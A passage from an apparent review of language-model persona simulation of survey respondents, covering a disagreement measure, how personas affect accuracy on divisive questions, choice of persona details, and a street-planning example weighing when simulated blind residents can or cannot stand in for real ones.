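Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of people who chose position *x*<sub>i</sub>, *μ* is the average position and *d* is the length of the scale. If everyone chooses the same point, *D* is 0. If half choose 1 and half choose 5 on a five-point scale, each person is half the scale's length from the average, and *D* is 1. If half choose 2 and half choose 4, *D* is 0.42. Entropy would give both splits the same score because it ignores how far apart the answers are.

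With personas, the models came closer to the real spread of answers on divisive questions than on the others. Without personas, the reverse was true. A model with no persona tends to repeat one answer. If 95% of people give that answer, as they might on whether a man may beat his wife, the model is only 5 points out. On a question that divides people evenly, such as whether freedom or security matters more, repeating one answer puts it 50 points out. Personas make the model's answers vary, which helps when people differ but can introduce false disagreement when they mostly agree.

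There were exceptions on the German general survey. The Llama models did better on divisive questions even without personas, and the Qwen models did better on less divisive questions with three of the six methods for choosing persona details.

The result seems to conflict with SimBench, where tuned models did worst on divisive questions. The personas may explain the difference. SimBench mostly asked models about whole groups, whereas Fröhling and colleagues supplied five answers from each real participant, which means much of the variety came from the survey. They also scored only the combined answers to each question, so the personas could have matched the population while giving the wrong answer for many individuals.

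The choice of details made a clear difference. The best personas used the five answers that correlated most strongly with the answer to the target question, or the five that were most useful in a standard statistical model. Asking the language model to choose the details worked less well, and its choices were unstable. Even for the largest Llama model, the most frequent choice for a question appeared in only 57% of runs on average, and for the smallest in about 15%.

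The best method needs people's answers to the target question to calculate those correlations, but a researcher who already has those answers doesn't need a simulation. The method is more useful when an earlier survey has asked something similar, which is how Fröhling and colleagues suggest using it. They did not test randomly chosen details or a conventional statistical method for filling in missing answers, so we can't tell from their study how much the language model adds.

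Relevant opinions seem to be more useful than a long description. Fröhling and colleagues report that Hwang, Majumder and Tandon found that a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as their demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. Fröhling and colleagues also cite a study in which adding irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with correct answers.

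The persona details that most change a model's answers may not be the ones that most affect people's views. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) had two models comment on street photographs as 24 different personas. The personas described the scenes in similar words but judged them differently, and a persona's economic status affected those judgements more than its gender, politics or personality. The study compared personas only with one another, so it can't show whether rich and poor people see streets so differently.

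### How faithful a persona needs to be

Whether these failures matter depends on what the persona is used for. Suppose a city plans to remove the kerbs from a shopping street so that pedestrians and cars share the space. A planner might use a model to think of objections, to estimate how many residents would support the plan, or to replace a meeting with blind residents, some of whom use kerbs to find their way.

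A persona doesn't have to be representative to help the planner think of objections. The planner can check whether an objection makes sense, and one that no resident has raised may still be worth considering. The main risk is that an argument labelled "from a blind resident" sounds as though it draws on a blind person's experience. The planner could avoid this with a perspective prompt that asks how the street might be dangerous for someone who can't see it.

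To estimate support, the planner needs accurate shares, which can be checked only against real answers. Simulations have done well at some tasks of this kind. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that one method ranked 57 personal-care products by how likely people were to buy them, about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey. It also reports that naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages in a European survey from −0.03 to 0.52, though this still leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

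Personas may not be the best way to get such an estimate. Jang and colleagues got more accurate results by asking directly what percentage of the public would choose each option. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) likewise gave models facts about whole countries rather than personas, asked them to estimate how far people misjudge others' support for climate action, and checked the estimates against a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. For the kerb plan, a small survey of residents would at least show whether the model's estimate was far off, and could be used to correct it as Mehrotra and colleagues propose.

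Even though they drew on interviews and survey answers, Park and colleagues' simulations typically overstated the effects in five social science experiments by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned a study from such a simulation might recruit only about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

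Replacing the meeting is the hardest use to justify. The model would have to reflect the disagreements among blind residents, including those of people with unusual needs, and the evidence suggests it would miss many of them. It would also have to raise problems the planner hadn't thought to ask about. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of people with impaired vision than to what such people said themselves, and a sighted planner would find it hard to notice the difference.

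Wang and colleagues would object to replacing people with simulated participants even if the simulations were more accurate. Researchers have a history of studying disability by blindfolding sighted people instead of involving blind people, and carers' wish for medical treatment has often overshadowed autistic people's preference for acceptance and accommodation. Even if a model predicted perfectly what blind residents would say, they would lose the chance to question the planner, change their minds or refuse to take part. Wang and colleagues accept that simulated participants can be useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it, or when the material would distress people. The city's planner could use a model to prepare better questions for the meeting.
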